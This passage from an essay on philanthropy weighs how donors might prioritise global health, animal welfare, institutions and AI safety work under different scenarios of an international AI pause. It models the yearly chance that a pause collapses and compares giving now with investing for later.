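| Global health and poverty | More, especially slow projects | Less for slow projects, more for sharing income from AI |
| Farmed animals | More valuable | Unclear |
| Institutions | More valuable | Much more valuable |
| AI safety | More for slow research | More for research that AI can carry on |

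Plan A and a strict halt differ most clearly in their effect on slow research. James Faville, commenting on Dickens's *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, pointed out that automated researchers could do a lot of thinking in a few years. A donor could therefore leave a 20-year project in philosophy or vaccine science to them under Plan A, but people would have to do most of it under a strict halt.

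Very fast growth could worsen some dangers before it eased others. If one country grew faster than its rival, the military balance might change within a few years, and preventing war would become urgent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most misuse of AI by criminals and small groups looks manageable, but that biological attacks might be easier to carry out than to stop. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks would therefore be valuable in the early years.

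AI could make clean energy very cheap, but the economy would use far more energy. A 200-fold rise in output in the 2030s would double total emissions even if emissions per dollar of output fell by 99 per cent. An emissions limit that governments agreed on before this growth began could matter more than any single invention.

Global poverty would come to depend mostly on who received the income from AI. One per cent of the scenario's $1.6 million American dividend in 2035 would be $16,000 a year, about 15 times the income of someone at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. These dollars are hard to compare with today's, but a campaign that won poor countries even a small fixed share could do far more good than most aid projects. Poor countries would have to win that share early, while richer countries still needed their agreement.

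It is uncertain whether a delay would help or harm farmed animals. Lizka and West expect some technology to replace them, as tractors replaced oxen. Rethink Priorities worries that AI could instead make factory farming more profitable and much larger. One reader of its article suggested that people might become rich enough to pay for better treatment of animals. Its researchers agreed this was likely for higher-welfare meat but doubted that people would switch to lab-grown meat. Laws could also keep the industry going after it stops making economic sense. Lizka and West mention that the US government buys surplus farm products, which supports livestock farming even when there are too few customers for the meat.

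Institutions matter even more under Plan A because most people would lose their jobs. Kokotajlo fears that governments would then have less reason to care about citizens, who would be "just mouths to feed". Social change would also be slower than economic change, since people would still think and argue at the usual speed and a legislature could not pass ten years' worth of good laws in one year, even if factories produced that many years' worth of goods.

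### The chance of collapse

Any project that needs the pause to last is worth less if the pause might end early. If the chance of collapse is q in each year, a benefit due in year t keeps

(1 − q)ᵗ

of its value. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit in year 20 keeps 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. That rate is reasonable as a starting point. The four treaties in which rival great powers limited their own forces lasted 18 years on average, which corresponds to about 5.5 per cent a year.

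The table applies the formula to four examples, on the assumption that a collapse destroys all later benefits. The nets protect people for three years, which a reader of the Rethink Priorities article gives as their approximate lifespan. The vaccine is ready after ten years and saves lives for the next 20. The clean-energy plant takes five years to build and then runs for 30. The invested money earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, and the donor spends it in year 20.

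| Project | 1% yearly chance of collapse | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| Vaccine research | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| Clean-energy plant | 82% | 38% | 17% |
| Invested money, compared with giving it now | 217% | 95% | 32% |

At 5 per cent, the nets keep two and a half times as much of their value as the vaccine. The vaccine would be the better project only if its undiscounted benefits per dollar were at least two and a half times as large as the nets'.

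The table is too pessimistic about projects that would help people even after a collapse. A child saved from malaria by a bed net stays alive unless the collapse leads to a disaster. A vaccine would also remain useful if governments took several years to build superintelligence after the treaty failed. If half of a benefit survived a collapse, a project due in year 20 would keep 68 per cent of its value instead of 36.

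Some work is useful only if the pause collapses. If the chance of collapse is 5 per cent a year, the pause has a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within 20 years, so plans for that emergency are more likely to be needed than not. Donors to every cause would also benefit from a more stable treaty. If better inspections cut the yearly chance of collapse to 4 per cent, the benefit in year 20 would keep 44 per cent of its value instead of 36 per cent, an increase of almost a quarter.

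The chance of collapse would vary from year to year. An agreement with a five-year term is most likely to end at renewal, so donors could favour projects that produce results before then. Donors would also learn from how the negotiations went.

Under Plan A, the value of long projects is discounted further, because permitted AI could make them obsolete even if the agreement held. Lizka and West use 10 per cent a year as a simple allowance for this. If the agreement also has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a benefit due in year 20 keeps only about 4 per cent of its value. Under a strict halt, the discount for obsolescence would be much smaller, so the value of long projects would depend mainly on how long the treaty lasted.

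### Giving now or investing

Donors can also invest their money and give it later. In a podcast interview on patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that many should invest for decades or even centuries. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes more than $125,000 in a century. Later donors will also know more. Nobody could have funded malaria nets 200 years ago, because people did not know about germs and the nets did not exist.

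Trammell thinks patient donors can wait to spend partly because others do not. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) notes that one donor's spending affects what others spend on the same cause. In the model in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), patient donors often invest everything for a long time while impatient ones pay for present needs.

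A war could destroy a philanthropic fund before the money is spent, or its trustees could drift away from its purpose. The world could also become so rich that it no longer needed the money. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) also argues that poor people who received the money now could invest it themselves at the same rate. If they would rather spend it, the donor needs a good reason to overrule them.

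If a pause has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, saving money to spend later becomes less attractive. If money becomes useless after a collapse, savings have to earn about 5.3 per cent a year to break even, assuming that a dollar does as much good later as now. Shares might earn more than that under a strict halt, but only slightly.

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for large donors to invest now, perhaps multiply their money 10- to 100-fold, and spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when they could hire huge numbers of AI researchers. MacAskill estimates that a large donor might give away about 5 per cent of its current budget before the end of 2029.

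*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) recommends 30 to 50 per cent, because other donors own AI shares too. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the money for a cause. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the same donor might later give $10 billion out of a trillion, or 1 per cent. New organisations also need time to learn, however much money they get later. One commenter on the piece wanted early funding for experiments in growing food under nuclear-winter conditions, because the experiments take years and the risk of war may rise as powerful AI approaches.

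A strict halt would remove most of the reason to save for an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would be delayed and AI shares would probably fall. Donors who had already invested heavily in AI might lose much of their money just when they wanted to spend it on the other causes, so they have good reason to own some assets that don't depend on AI. Under Plan A, donors' returns could be very high, but so could everyone else's, and Carol N's objection would fully apply.

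Trammell said in 2020 that patient donors should keep waiting during the COVID-19 pandemic, because governments were already willing to spend and most of the damage would come within a few years. Trammell thought these donors should act when a crisis has unusually long-lasting effects. The negotiations over an AI pause, and perhaps its first years, would seem to meet that standard, though Trammell was not discussing a pause.

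In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) proposes that donors who are unsure when the singularity will come, after which money no longer matters, plan to give equal amounts each year until then. If it is equally likely to come in 5 or 10 years, they give 15 per cent of their starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. With a median of seven years, donors in Dickens's model give about 20 per cent at first and less later.

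Under the same rule, if a pause has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year and money becomes useless as soon as it collapses, the donor should give about 16 per cent in the first year. The pause would last 20 years on average, but an early collapse would waste everything the donor had saved. If superintelligence arrived two years after a collapse, the figure would fall to 9 per cent. With no such delay but only a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse, it would be 5 per cent.

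Dickens leaves out investment returns. One reader thought, based on recent results, that funds specialising in AI might earn 50 to 100 per cent a year. Dickens replied that shares often do worse after a few very good years, and generally assumes returns of 5 per cent after inflation.

### Preparing before anyone signs

Governments have not agreed to a pause, so donors have to decide how much to rely on one happening. Suppose a slow project does 100 units of good under a lasting pause but only 10 without one, while a quick project does 30 either way. The slow project is better only if the chance of a lasting pause is above about 22 per cent.

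Plan A gives it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, which would favour the quick project. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end. The upper part of that range would favour the slow project, although the estimate also covers domestic laws that need no international cooperation.

Donors can prepare for more than one outcome. Dickens argues that individuals should usually specialise while the community as a whole prepares for several futures. Rethink Priorities warns that a cause loses experts and money if people stop working on it until AI's effects become clear. Before a pause, a fairly small budget could keep experienced teams together in vaccine research, nuclear diplomacy and animal advocacy. Donors could then expand those teams' work quickly if governments agreed to one.
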